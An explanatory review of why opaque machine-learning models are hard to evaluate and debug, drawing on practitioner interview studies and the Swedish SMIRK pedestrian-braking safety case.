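# Evaluating and debugging opaque machine-learning models: what practitioners say they need

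## Why opaque models are hard to test and repair

In machine learning, software derives its behaviour from examples. Developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts those values until the function reproduces the examples well. The trained function is the model. Hospitals, carmakers and software companies use such models, and many of them are opaque, which means that people cannot tell how the model gets from an input to an output by reading the code or the parameters.

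Opacity makes models harder to evaluate and to debug. Evaluation means gathering evidence about how well a model behaves, and debugging means finding and removing the cause of a wrong or strange output. A team may know its model's error rate to a tenth of a percent without knowing what causes the errors, or fix one embarrassing output without learning how many others exist. Practitioners, the people who build, test, deploy or maintain these systems for a living, report problems with both evaluation and debugging. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 interview and survey studies. Of these, 19 reported that models are hard to test and debug because they lack a specification, a statement of what a system must and must not do that is precise enough to check.

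### From a faulty line to millions of numbers

Ordinary software usually has a specification, even if only an informal one. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A tester enters an order of exactly £50, expects free delivery and sees a £4 charge. A programmer reads the code, finds a line that checks for orders above £50 instead of £50 or above, and changes one symbol. The programmer then reruns the test, along with all the older tests in case the change broke something else.

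Debugging a real program takes a lot of skill, but it rests on the assumption that someone documented, or at least understood, at design time which output each input should produce (Santhanam, 2020, *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems*). A defect is behaviour that departs from that expectation.

Suppose a small image classifier classifies photographs as either "dog" or "bear". Its developers labelled the photographs by hand, trained a network on most of them and held out 10,000 as a test set. The classifier gets 9,900 of those right, an accuracy of 99%. One of the 100 failures is a black Labrador misclassified as a bear.

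Nobody is likely to find that mistake in the code, which is short and may be flawless. A programmer who steps through the computation will see correct multiplications and additions on millions of parameters, or billions or trillions in a large language model. No document stated what the classifier should do with this photograph, and some mistakes of this kind fall within the expected statistical error. As Santhanam puts it, "there is no simple way to define a defect". The cause is also hard to identify. Someone may have mislabelled other black dogs in the training data, the data may have included too few of them, or the developers may have chosen an unsuitable network or tuned the training badly. Several of these may be true at once. Conventional bugs, such as a wrong call to a software library, still occur too, and programmers fix them in the usual way.

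Researchers disagree about how opaque models are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons, the units that make up a network, do a job people can recognise. In an older image classifier, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them did. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). At the AI company Anthropic, the team that studies the insides of models has moved away from its long-term aim of understanding them fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift toward work that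 can help safety within about 18 months, including the search for root causes of unwanted behaviour.

Readable neurons would help with debugging, but understanding what a neuron responds to is not the same as finding a faulty line of code. If a model labels a Labrador as a bear and a developer finds a neuron that responds to snow, the developer must still show that the neuron caused the error and work out what else removing it would change.

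### What a score of 99% leaves out

A classifier that is 99% accurate on 10,000 test photographs fails on 100 of them, but the score doesn't show which ones. Suppose 120 of the photographs show black dogs at night, and all 100 failures are among them. The classifier is then right about black dogs at night only one time in six, although it classifies every other photograph correctly. Training tends to produce such patterns. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning keeps the overall error low by accepting worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones.

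Two models with the same accuracy can behave differently. For example, two dog-and-bear classifiers that each score 99% might have no errors in common. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks that were identical except for their random starting values. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard public collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images.

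A second gap appears when the classifier receives photographs unlike those in the test set. If a customer installs it behind a night camera, and black dogs at night rise from 1.2% of the photographs to 12%, accuracy drops from 99% to 90% even though the model's parameters have not changed. This is data shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data a system receives in use. One cause is a change in the mix of cases. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then deployed among military veterans or rural patients. Shift also occurs when the training data lacks some conditions, such as stop signs in harsh weather, or when developers had to simulate dangerous situations too rare to photograph.

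A team cannot tell from test scores alone which of its candidate models will work well in deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that the same training process can yield many models with equally strong held-out scores that can behave very differently once deployed. It documents this in computer vision, medical imaging, genomics and other fields. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained sets of models to rely on different features of the same data. They concluded that accuracy on familiar data is not enough to select the best model for unfamiliar data without additional assumptions.

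The 9,900 right answers may also have been right for the wrong reasons. The National Academies mention a real system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears, which researchers call a shortcut. Medicine has more alarming cases. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes how Haynes and colleagues covered up the lungs in chest X-rays and found that certain COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recounts how a pneumonia detector based its predictions on markers that differed between hospitals and happened to correlate with how common pneumonia was at each one.

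A held-out test set often misses such shortcuts because it comes from the same collection as the training data. If the bears stand in snow in both sets, a model that relies on the snow still scores well. Developers can paste the dogs onto snowy backgrounds and see if the output changes, or use an explanation tool that indicates which parts of an image influenced the output. But the pasting test only catches a shortcut that somebody already suspects.

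### Who decides what counts as right

All of these checks need a test oracle, which is a label, rule or person that decides whether a test's output is right. The online shop's delivery rule is one oracle, and the labels on the classifier's 10,000 test photographs are another. People assigned those labels, and people make mistakes. If one label in a hundred is wrong, a classifier that makes no errors would score 99%. Once the classifier is in use, photographs arrive without labels, so a person has to check them to find out whether an output of "bear" is right.

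The difficulty is older than modern machine learning. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" programs and describes a partial remedy called the pseudo-oracle, in which engineers run several systems built for the same task on the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a sign of error. This takes extra computing, and separately built systems can make the same mistake. For example, two networks trained on images of bears in snow could both label a husky in snow as a bear.

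Another substitute is a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the outputs for related inputs without specifying what either output should be. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists it among the popular kinds of oracle. For example, a mirror image of a dog should receive the same label as the original. Such a rule can expose inconsistencies in unlabelled photographs, so it is easy to apply at scale. But it cannot establish that the labels are correct, because a classifier that outputs "bear" for every picture would also pass the mirror test.

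Writing better rules is hard because, as *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes, many of the properties people want are difficult to state formally and require domain expertise. For example, nobody has a formula for "this image contains a dog". The National Academies observe that, in practice, the training examples replace the written specification. That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input, so safety depends on assuming that the model behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between its training examples.

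### Repairs that break something else

The usual way to fix the Labrador error is to collect more photographs of dark dogs and retrain. But retraining adjusts parameters across the whole network, so it can change outputs that have nothing to do with dark dogs. Suppose the new version corrects 60 of the 100 old failures but gets 30 photographs wrong that the old one got right. Accuracy rises to 99.3%, but the product gets worse for the customers who own those 30 dogs.

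Yan and colleagues call such cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong; in the example it is 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. On ImageNet, they found a rate above zero for every pair of old and new models they measured. When they replaced AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the images were still negative flips. When they trained the same design twice, the error rate stayed almost the same, at about 30%, but 6.44% of the images were negative flips.

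They also reduced the damage by penalising the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on the examples that the old model got right. This lowered the 6.44% to 2.35%. Later work has not eliminated the problem. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied updates that add new categories, such as teaching the dog-and-bear classifier to recognise wolves. On ImageNet, their method lowered the flip rate from 9.15% to about 6%. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that the problem is also prevalent in text models, across a standard set of language tasks.

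Updates can break ordinary software too, and the older tests exist to catch this. But a programmer can often see which parts of a program a changed line affects. After retraining a model, a team has to evaluate the whole model again, and it will notice flipped predictions only on labelled photographs.

A known shortcut can be hard to repair because the examples needed for the repair are scarce. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on small image datasets with a strong false cue. The most consistent method adds altered copies of training images, each changed just enough to flip the model's output, so that the model stops relying on the cue. The other four require labels showing which images contain the cue. For the classifier, someone would have to mark every photograph with snow, which is often infeasible for a large collection, and the automated tool Delzer and Bender tried performed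 poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. Choosing the settings for a repair also became unreliable with so few dogs in snow to check against.

### Absent in what sense?

Practitioners who know all this often want evaluation to give them more than a score. They want it to show that the model produces no strange outcomes, meaning outputs that nobody ruled out in advance but that the people responsible would reject on seeing them. For example, a model might label a toddler in a brown snowsuit as a bear, an error the developers had no rule against because nobody had thought of it.

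Testers cannot try a model on every possible input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible values for each of its three colour channels, can take 256 to the power of 150,528 forms, a number with more than 360,000 digits. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, but the recognisable photographs among them still far outnumber the images in any test set. A test therefore covers only a sample of the inputs, and passing it does not show that the model handles the rest correctly.

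Writing the strange outcome into the specification does not work either. A team can test a narrow rule, such as "do not label toddlers in snowsuits as bears", but only if someone thought to include it. A broad rule, such as "output 'bear' only for bears", covers every case, but the team cannot check it without an oracle that can identify bears.

How much a team can show depends on what it asks for. The strictest request is that the outcome never happens, which requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. For an image x of a Labrador, such a proof might establish that every image x′ whose pixels differ from those of x by no more than a small amount ε, or ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, receives the same label as x. One proof covers far more images than a team could test one by one. But it doesn't cover a second photograph of the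 Labrador from another angle, and if the label for x is wrong, the proof guarantees the same wrong label for every image in the range. The National Academies judge that the properties such proofs can establish are highly restrictive and that the methods don't scale to large, deep networks.

A team may decide to tolerate failures if they are rare enough. It then has to show that the failure rate, the probability that an input drawn from real use leads to an unacceptable output, stays below a threshold that someone has chosen and can defend. No one needs to foresee each kind of failure, as long as a person looking at the output would recognise it as wrong. But the test sample has to be large, because 10,000 photographs will most likely contain no example of a failure that occurs once in a million. It also has to resemble real use, because a failure rate measured on daylight photographs is of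 very little help in predicting how often the model will fail at night.

The remaining version allows the strange outcome as long as someone or something detects it in time. Detection helps little unless there is a safe response and enough time to carry it out. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again, but once a program has sent out a bear alert, it is too late to prevent it. The National Academies recommend that each learned component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. These detectors can miss novel objects because a network learns to represent only the aspects of an image that its training task required. If nothing in the dog-and-bear photographs made size matter, the network may represent a teddy bear and a grizzly in the same way, and the detector will not raise an alarm. Engineers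 can estimate how often this happens by holding back some unusual objects from training and counting how many the detector catches. The estimate is valid only if future novelties resemble the ones they held back, and nobody can test that before the system goes into use.

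## Montreal interviews: the quality problems that had no remedy

*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), one of the more detailed interview studies of practitioners, comes from Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering university. The researchers asked 42 people which quality problems they had run into, what had caused them and how they coped. Fourteen worked for MoovAI, a Montreal company that builds machine-learning systems for clients and was the researchers' industrial partner. The researchers found nearly all the others by searching GitHub, a code-sharing site, for people who described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers.

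The researchers kept 36 of the 42 interviews. They dropped three because the interviewees had never worked on a machine-learning system, one because the interviewee had less than a year's experience, and two because of a language barrier. The paper's abstract gives the number kept as 37, but these exclusions leave 36, and the paper's description of the interviewees also covers 36 people.

Two researchers labelled each transcript and a third settled their disagreements. The team used the labels to list 18 recurring quality issues and 21 strategies that interviewees used against them. The team then sent a questionnaire to other practitioners, asking them to rate how often they met each issue on a scale from 1 to 5, and kept the 21 responses from people with at least three years' experience.

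Seven of the 18 issues directly concern evaluation and debugging. Interviewees had some way of coping with only two of them.

### Good scores, disappointing products

Côté and colleagues call a team's ability to judge the quality of its models and datasets "evaluability". Five interviewees said that models that did well on test data had disappointed them in use. Data shift explains some of these cases, but the researchers found that a test score can mislead even when the test data resembles the data in use.

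One cause is that the score measures something other than what the product is for. A shop's recommendation model can become more accurate by suggesting products that customers are likely to buy anyway and earn the shop very little. Another cause is that the model is only one part of a system. An interviewee who worked on a search engine said that improving the part that interprets queries might not improve the results, which also depend on the part that interprets the items.

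Interviewees dealt with this by testing models in live use. A team with a trading system, for example, can compare the new model's profit with the old one's. Where live testing was impossible, they asked experts or users to judge the outputs. Both methods measure how well the product serves its purpose more directly than a test score does, but in a live test customers see the failures as soon as the team does.

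The second evaluability issue is that a good measure of success for a live test can be hard to find. An interviewee who built recommendation systems could only track how many purchases customers returned, on the theory that happy customers return fewer items. She called this "just a belief". Another interviewee could not convince her manager that the system was worth having, because the manager doubted her metrics.

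Some teams simulate the conditions of use to try to avoid live tests, but this causes other problems. One interviewee's simulation gave the model data that would arrive only after a delay in real use. Once deployed, the model had to predict further into the future than planned. Another interviewee put a lot of work into a simulation, then concluded that she should have moved sooner to an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others the old one.

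The last evaluability issue concerns the data. Before a project starts, someone has to find out how many labels are wrong, which values are missing and whether the columns mean what their names suggest. One interviewee found irrelevant and harmful images in a public dataset. Another had tried several checking tools and decided it took less time to throw away any data that looked suspicious. A third, asked to name the most pressing problem in the field, wanted to "just push one button and understand the data quality". Without such a check, teams struggle to estimate how long cleaning will take, or even to tell whether the project is feasible.

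These problems led seven interviewees to deploy poor models and one to spend a lot of time on improvements that brought no real value.

### Bugs that began in the data

All three debuggability issues in the study concern the data that flows through a system rather than unreadable parameters.

To fix a bug, a programmer usually starts by reproducing it, which requires the same input. One interviewee's recommendation system represented items such as products with lists of numbers called embeddings, and every day it overwrote them with new ones. By the time she heard about a bug, the embeddings that had triggered it were often gone. Outside suppliers cause the same problem when they revise their records. A weather service used by another interviewee corrected its old readings without notice after discovering a sensor had been broken. Côté and colleagues report that teams tend to ignore bugs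 they can't reproduce, and that the people relying on the system then trust it less.

The interviewee whose embeddings vanished began saving a temporary copy of every record that a model used. This works, but it takes a lot of storage, and once she deletes the copies, she can no longer reproduce the older bugs.

Debugging is also hard in streaming systems, which process records one at a time as they arrive. To find the step where a value went wrong, an engineer has to know what the value should look like after each step. She could compare it with the average in a stored table, but a stream has no such table unless she first copies all the data into one. Some intermediate values, such as embeddings, are also meaningless to people.

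The third debuggability issue arises when the fault is in data that another team manages. That team has its own priorities, so the exchange of messages can be long, and tracing the fault may involve several teams in turn.

Opacity appears in the study under the heading of explainability. One interviewee used Shapley values, which divide a model's output among the input features, and saw a feature raising the output when she was sure it should lower it. She said the method "produces more questions than answers". Another interviewee showed users the asking prices of similar houses alongside an estimated house price, so they could check the estimate without an explanation of how the model had reached it.

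### Five problems without a remedy

The table lists the seven issues, along with the number of questionnaire respondents who rated each one 4 or 5 for frequency.

| Problem | Way of coping in use | Rated it frequent (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores do not predict performance in use | Test live, or ask experts and users | 11 |
| No good measure of the business goal | None | 13 |
| Simulations of real use are inaccurate | None | 12 |
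| The quality of a dataset is hard to judge | None | 10 |
| Data has changed, so a bug cannot be reproduced | Save copies of the data | 4 |
| Data streams are hard to inspect | None | 4 |
| The fault is in data that another team manages | None | 12 |

"None" means that nobody in the study described a strategy for the problem. Practitioners could still work around some problems by discarding suspicious data or skipping the simulation, but they still wouldn't know how good the data or the simulation was.

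According to Côté and colleagues, four of the five most common issues had no remedy. They rank dataset quality first because ten of the 12 people who rated it called it frequent. But nine others skipped the question, so those ten are less than half of all 21 respondents. The result for data that other teams manage is firmer, because ten respondents gave that issue the highest possible score, twice as many as for any other.

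The researchers then looked for remedies in the literature. For dataset quality, they recommend software that charts the data and tools that detect errors automatically. In one study they cite, pre-trained language models found errors in tables without any training examples, and with ten labelled examples they outperformed the best existing methods. A team can also estimate the lowest error rate any model could reach on a dataset. If two identical records have different labels, for instance, no model can get both right. For data streams, the researchers point to Dagger, a debugger that shows the value of a variable at each step and compares it across runs.

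The researchers' other suggestions are mostly organizational. Teams should agree on a measure of success with the business side, and should check the quality of an outside supplier's customer support before relying on that supplier. To get faults in other teams' data fixed sooner, companies could hold meetings where model builders show the data teams what depends on their work, give higher priority to bugs that affect models, and employ engineers who know both the models and the data sources. The researchers offer no specific remedy for inaccurate simulations.

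Côté and colleagues did not test any of these ideas. The first item on their list of future research is to measure how common the interviewees' strategies are and how well they work.

### Reports from elsewhere

The meta-summary by Nahar and colleagues covers papers up to 2022, so its evidence is separate from the Montreal interviews. The 50 papers report 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, although some people may have taken part in more than one study. Much of the trouble with missing specifications concerns acceptance thresholds, the measured values a system must reach before release. Nobody expects a model to be right every time, so someone has to decide how many mistakes, and what kinds, are acceptable. An accuracy of 99% might be enough for sorting holiday photographs of dogs and bears but far too low for a bear alarm at a campsite.

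Several of the Montreal problems also appear in the meta-summary. Seventeen papers report that practitioners find it hard to translate business goals into performance metrics, and 17 report struggles with data quality. Five report that testing models in live use, the method the Montreal interviewees preferred, is difficult and often doesn't happen. Live tests take a long time to produce a meaningful result, and the result depends on how users behave as well as on the model. Nahar and colleagues conclude that there is much more agreement about what the challenges are than about how to overcome them.

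Complaints can be similar in quite different places, as one of the 50 papers shows. For *What is Software Quality for AI Engineers?*, Golendukhina, Lenarduzzi and Felderer (2022) interviewed people at ten small Austrian companies, and eight of them named data handling as their biggest issue. One said that problems with data were "our job's description".

Practitioners who distrust a single score often write their own tests. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners. All of them tried to raise overall scores but also looked at how their models handled real cases. Ten had built test sets for failures they suspected. One, who worked on a voice assistant, kept lists of common typing errors with the outputs the model should give. The other eight did no such testing but wished they could; one said no system was easy to set up.

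The same interviews revealed a debugging problem that is missing from the Montreal list. At 12 of the 18 practitioners' organisations, customer service staff passed users' complaints on to the engineers. Most were single examples or broad descriptions, which the engineers found hard to reproduce. Cabrera and colleagues later built Zeno, a tool for testing a model on chosen groups of inputs. In four case studies, practitioners used it to repeat analyses they had done by hand and to find new systematic failures. Zeno is only a partial remedy for misleading scores, because someone still has to choose the groups.

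*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 30 practitioners. Nineteen said user feedback was one of the ways they learned that a model was not working properly, and 16 named monitoring tools. When asked to choose their five main challenges with deployed models from a list, 19 picked silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without an error message. Seventeen picked data unlike the training data, 17 picked a lack of transparency, and only four picked troubleshooting system failures. Troubleshooting may be easy, or teams may rarely get as far as troubleshooting silent failures because they don't notice them.

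The meaning of quality also depends on the product. For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners and checked their findings with a survey of 50 more. Practitioners put efficiency ahead of correctness for applications that must respond in real time. A team that compares models only on accuracy may therefore reject a faster model that would suit such an application better. Interviewees also described data imbalance, in which some kinds of example are scarce, as a major obstacle to correctness and robustness. Fraud detection is a typical case, because nearly all transactions are legitimate.

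The newest evidence concerns systems already in use. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly from practitioners and vendors. The most frequently reported challenge, in 31 sources, was finding the root cause of a problem in a system with many connected parts. Organisational and skill gaps, such as unclear responsibility for monitoring, came next with 30 sources. Opaque and unpredictable models were reported in 17.

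These figures fit the Montreal complaint about faults in other teams' data. Software now does most of the detection and alerting, but people still investigate the causes largely by hand. None of the sources described monitoring a whole system, from the incoming data to the effect on the business. An alert can therefore show that a model's outputs have changed without showing where the change began.

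The ranking deserves some caution because about two-thirds of the mentions of challenges come from papers and websites that present a monitoring method or tool, and the people behind a tool have a reason to stress the problem it addresses. There is also little evidence that these tools work. Of the 78 sources that present one, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live use.

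### People who worry less about black boxes

Some practitioners find opaque models much less troubling. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) conducted 17 interviews, mostly at start-ups and small companies. Several interviewees felt they could understand a model well enough by trying different inputs and examining the outputs. These experiments, combined with careful records of each version, eased their concerns about using black boxes. Earlier research had suggested that this kind of probing did not give practitioners the transparency they needed.

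At one shopping start-up, for example, the team changed a recommendation model to maximise clicks, and it began to recommend blurry pictures and "weird" content. The team didn't have to look inside the model to understand why. It was maximising clicks as they had intended, but clicks were the wrong objective. They responded by probing the model more strictly.

That is a good argument against blaming opacity for every debugging problem. It is a weaker argument for relying on probing, because the team introduced the stricter checks only after the blurry pictures appeared.

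The relaxed attitude was also most common where people thought little could go wrong. An executive at a health diagnostics start-up said explanations were unnecessary because the product only supported a human diagnosis. The executive estimated that a bad outcome meant a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might see it differently. A carmaker that must build a safety argument for a neural network could hardly take the same view as the executive.

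Not everyone in the study agreed. The head of analytics at a property company had stopped using other firms' proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong. The technology chief of a consulting firm said that "nobody wants a black box model". A data scientist at a pet diagnostics company wanted explanations that would help users decide when to trust a prediction, but the methods the company had tried had not done this.

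Even the optimists lacked a settled way to evaluate their models. No two organisations followed the same process, and most relied on hand-picked test cases, which one interviewee called "weak but useful". At a pet-care start-up, the model's performance dropped unpredictably when the team retrained it on a larger collection of dog videos. The start-up couldn't afford to train several versions and keep the best, as a richer company might.

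Hopkins and Booth recorded how worried people were but did not check how many faults the probing had caught. Their interviews show that probing reassures practitioners, but we can't tell from them how far that reassurance is justified.

### How much interviews can prove

The results of all these studies depend on who agreed to take part. Côté and colleagues went through 200 listings of active users on question-and-answer websites, found 44 email addresses and received no replies. Golendukhina and colleagues tried to reach 95 companies and interviewed ten. Of the 85 people who consented to the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 33 finished it. Côté and colleagues acknowledge that people who take part may have had more trouble than most. About 40% of their interviewees came from a single consulting company.

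The samples are also too small for fine comparisons, so the order of the top few issues means very little. In the Montreal questionnaire, 12 of the 20 people (60%) who rated faults in other teams' data called them frequent. If the 20 had been a random sample of practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. They were not a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger than that.

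Researchers influence the answers through the categories they offer. Wang and colleagues asked about nine qualities, among them correctness, robustness and maintainability. The ability to evaluate a model was not one of the nine, so it could not rank first as it did in Montreal. Several of the researchers also had a tool to develop or test. MoovAI wanted to develop a platform for validating models, Cabrera and colleagues were designing Zeno, and Abdelkader and colleagues used their survey to test their own protocol. All of this favours needs that software can meet, though it doesn't make the answers false. Naveed and colleagues found 30 sources that report organisational and skill gaps and only ten that address them. For data drift, which is data shift that develops over time, they found nine sources that report the problem and 18 that address it.

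A more basic limit of self-report is that people can describe only the strange outcomes they noticed and the causes they found or think they found, so interviews miss silent failures. Côté and colleagues add that interviewees may be unwilling to admit mistakes, or may blame the technology for problems caused by their own inexperience.

Interviews are much better at showing that a problem exists and how it arises. One clear account of a system that overwrites its embeddings every night is enough to show why some bugs cannot be reproduced. Practitioners in Montreal, in Austria and in dozens of earlier studies all complain about data quality, so it is reasonable to believe that the problem is widespread.

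It is harder to infer what would help. One Montreal interviewee wanted to keep a history of her training data and started using a tool for it, but gave up within weeks because it took too much effort and her managers saw no value in it. Another interviewee's team built a storage system that made people document each dataset they added, then abandoned it because it was too much of a burden. Both got the sensible thing they had asked for and still gave it up, so researchers have to watch people use a remedy, and check whether they still use it a few months later, to learn if it meets a need.

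## Swedish vehicle makers: building a safety argument for a neural network

A group of Swedish vehicle firms and researchers listed what they lacked for testing neural networks, then spent several years trying to build it. Their project, SMILE, included Volvo Cars, the truck maker AB Volvo, the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon, and the research institute RISE. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's first phase, which consisted of six workshops with vehicle experts, a review of 64 papers and a survey.

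Forty-nine people who worked on safety-critical systems answered the survey in July and August 2017. Twenty worked mainly on vehicles and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine (59%) said their organisation found it particularly difficult to verify that machine learning meets its requirements. Only ten (20%) thought their organisation was well prepared. Borg and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and none of the respondents claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

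Respondents rated simulated test cases as the most promising remedy, and 18 called them extremely promising. They rated probabilistic methods, such as confidence intervals, as the least promising. These ratings are somewhat at odds, because engineers need statistics to estimate a failure rate on real roads from a thousand simulated drives without an accident.

### Requirements nobody knew how to write

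Workshop participants often returned to the example of a camera system that detects animals on the road. The car may hit an animal that the system misses, or be rear-ended if it brakes for one that isn't there. Participants wanted a network that avoided both mistakes in rain, at dusk and in sun glare, and they called this robustness. But they often used the word to mean little more than "something you can trust", which a tester cannot check.

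Some participants asked for a more formal way to write safety requirements, so that a tester could verify each one. They did not know which measure of accuracy a requirement should use, or whether it should set a target. They also wanted software that generates test cases, because engineers cannot write enough by hand. One survey respondent, who tested railway systems, expected tracing failures to their root causes to be critical. None of the solutions in the 64 papers dealt with writing requirements.

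The vehicle makers had to satisfy ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Under it, engineers grade each hazard from A to D by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and how well the driver can control it. The grade determines how strict development and testing must be. The standard also calls for source code reviews and for tests with enough structural coverage, which is the share of the program that the tests run.

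Neither practice suits a neural network. The online shop's delivery rule has two branches, so a tester can cover it with one order above £50 and one below. A network runs practically the same code for every photograph, so one picture of an elk gives almost complete coverage without showing whether the network will recognise the next elk. Code review doesn't help much either, because the mistakes are rarely in the code.

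The participants asked what coverage should mean for a network, and whether they could treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 sets numerical targets. The comparison is flawed because a second copy of a network makes the same mistake on the same picture and so gives no protection, whereas identical chips wear out at different times. Borg and colleagues concluded that the industry needed new standards rather than amendments to ISO 26262.

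The workshops also favoured a design called a safety cage, in which a novelty detector acts as a monitor. When an input is too unfamiliar, simpler software without machine learning takes over, and engineers can check that software by the usual methods. The design depends on how well the monitor works. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposed a framework for evaluating such monitors. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) compared three monitors on four network designs and found that the monitors became better at spotting unfamiliar inputs as the network improved, so a poor network may also have a poor monitor.

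### A brake for one simulated road

The project's third phase produced SMIRK, an emergency braking system to avoid hitting pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system with a complete safety case for the part that recognises pedestrians. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The code, data and test reports are public. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

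SMIRK's radar looks for objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, SMIRK sends a camera image to a pedestrian detector, a version of the widely used YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the network finds a pedestrian, the safety cage checks that the image resembles the training data and applies some common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. If both checks pass, the car brakes with full force.

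To build the argument, the team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. In its six stages, engineers define the component's role, set its safety requirements, prepare the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in training, and test it inside the complete system. Each stage produces a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for the smaller claims. At the data stage, for example, the main claim that the data is sufficient rests on the claims that the data requirements are adequate and that the data meets them. The evidence includes the record of a formal inspection and statistical checks of the images.

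The safety argument applies only under stated operating conditions, which the team deliberately kept narrow. SMIRK works on a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h.

The data requirements turn these conditions into rules for the images. The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and each property has its own list of checks. Completeness, for instance, requires images of crossing pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. For accuracy, the box that marks a pedestrian must contain the whole figure and be no more than 10% larger than necessary in either dimension.

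The simulator's catalogue offered eight suitable figures: three women, three men, a boy and a male road worker. The team ran each one through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. It trained the network on two of the men and one of the women, and kept a businesswoman, the boy and the road worker for the final verification. Engineers from Infotiv, a firm that had not helped develop the model, led that verification.

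The acceptance thresholds came largely from earlier work. The main one requires the system to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not calculate it from an acceptable number of injuries.

| Requirement | Limit | Result, cage off | Result, cage on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
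| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

These results come from the independent verification. SMIRK easily met two further requirements. It had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It also had to process ten images a second, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second.

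The last row of the table shows a failure that the safety case records as a pass. The requirement is that the system miss the pedestrian in no more than one image in 99% of five-image runs, so only 1% of runs may fail. The team reported its results against a limit of 3% instead. With its cage on, the system meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

### From ghost braking to a test result

The third row of the table started as a hazard identified in a workshop on risks, where the team found two ways SMIRK could hurt someone. It could miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it could brake hard for no reason, which the team called ghost braking. That can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

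The system-level safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "only if" rules out ghost braking, which is braking when no collision is imminent. From this, the team derived a requirement that the recognition component reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, and then set a limit of one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres.

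To test this, the team sent objects that were not pedestrians across the road, using spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the developers set the cut-off at 0.448, which kept false detections on the development data within the limit. But cylinders were the only one of these shapes in that data. On the developers' own test set, with spheres and cones, the network made 444 false detections in 105,588 images, or 0.42%, about four times the limit.

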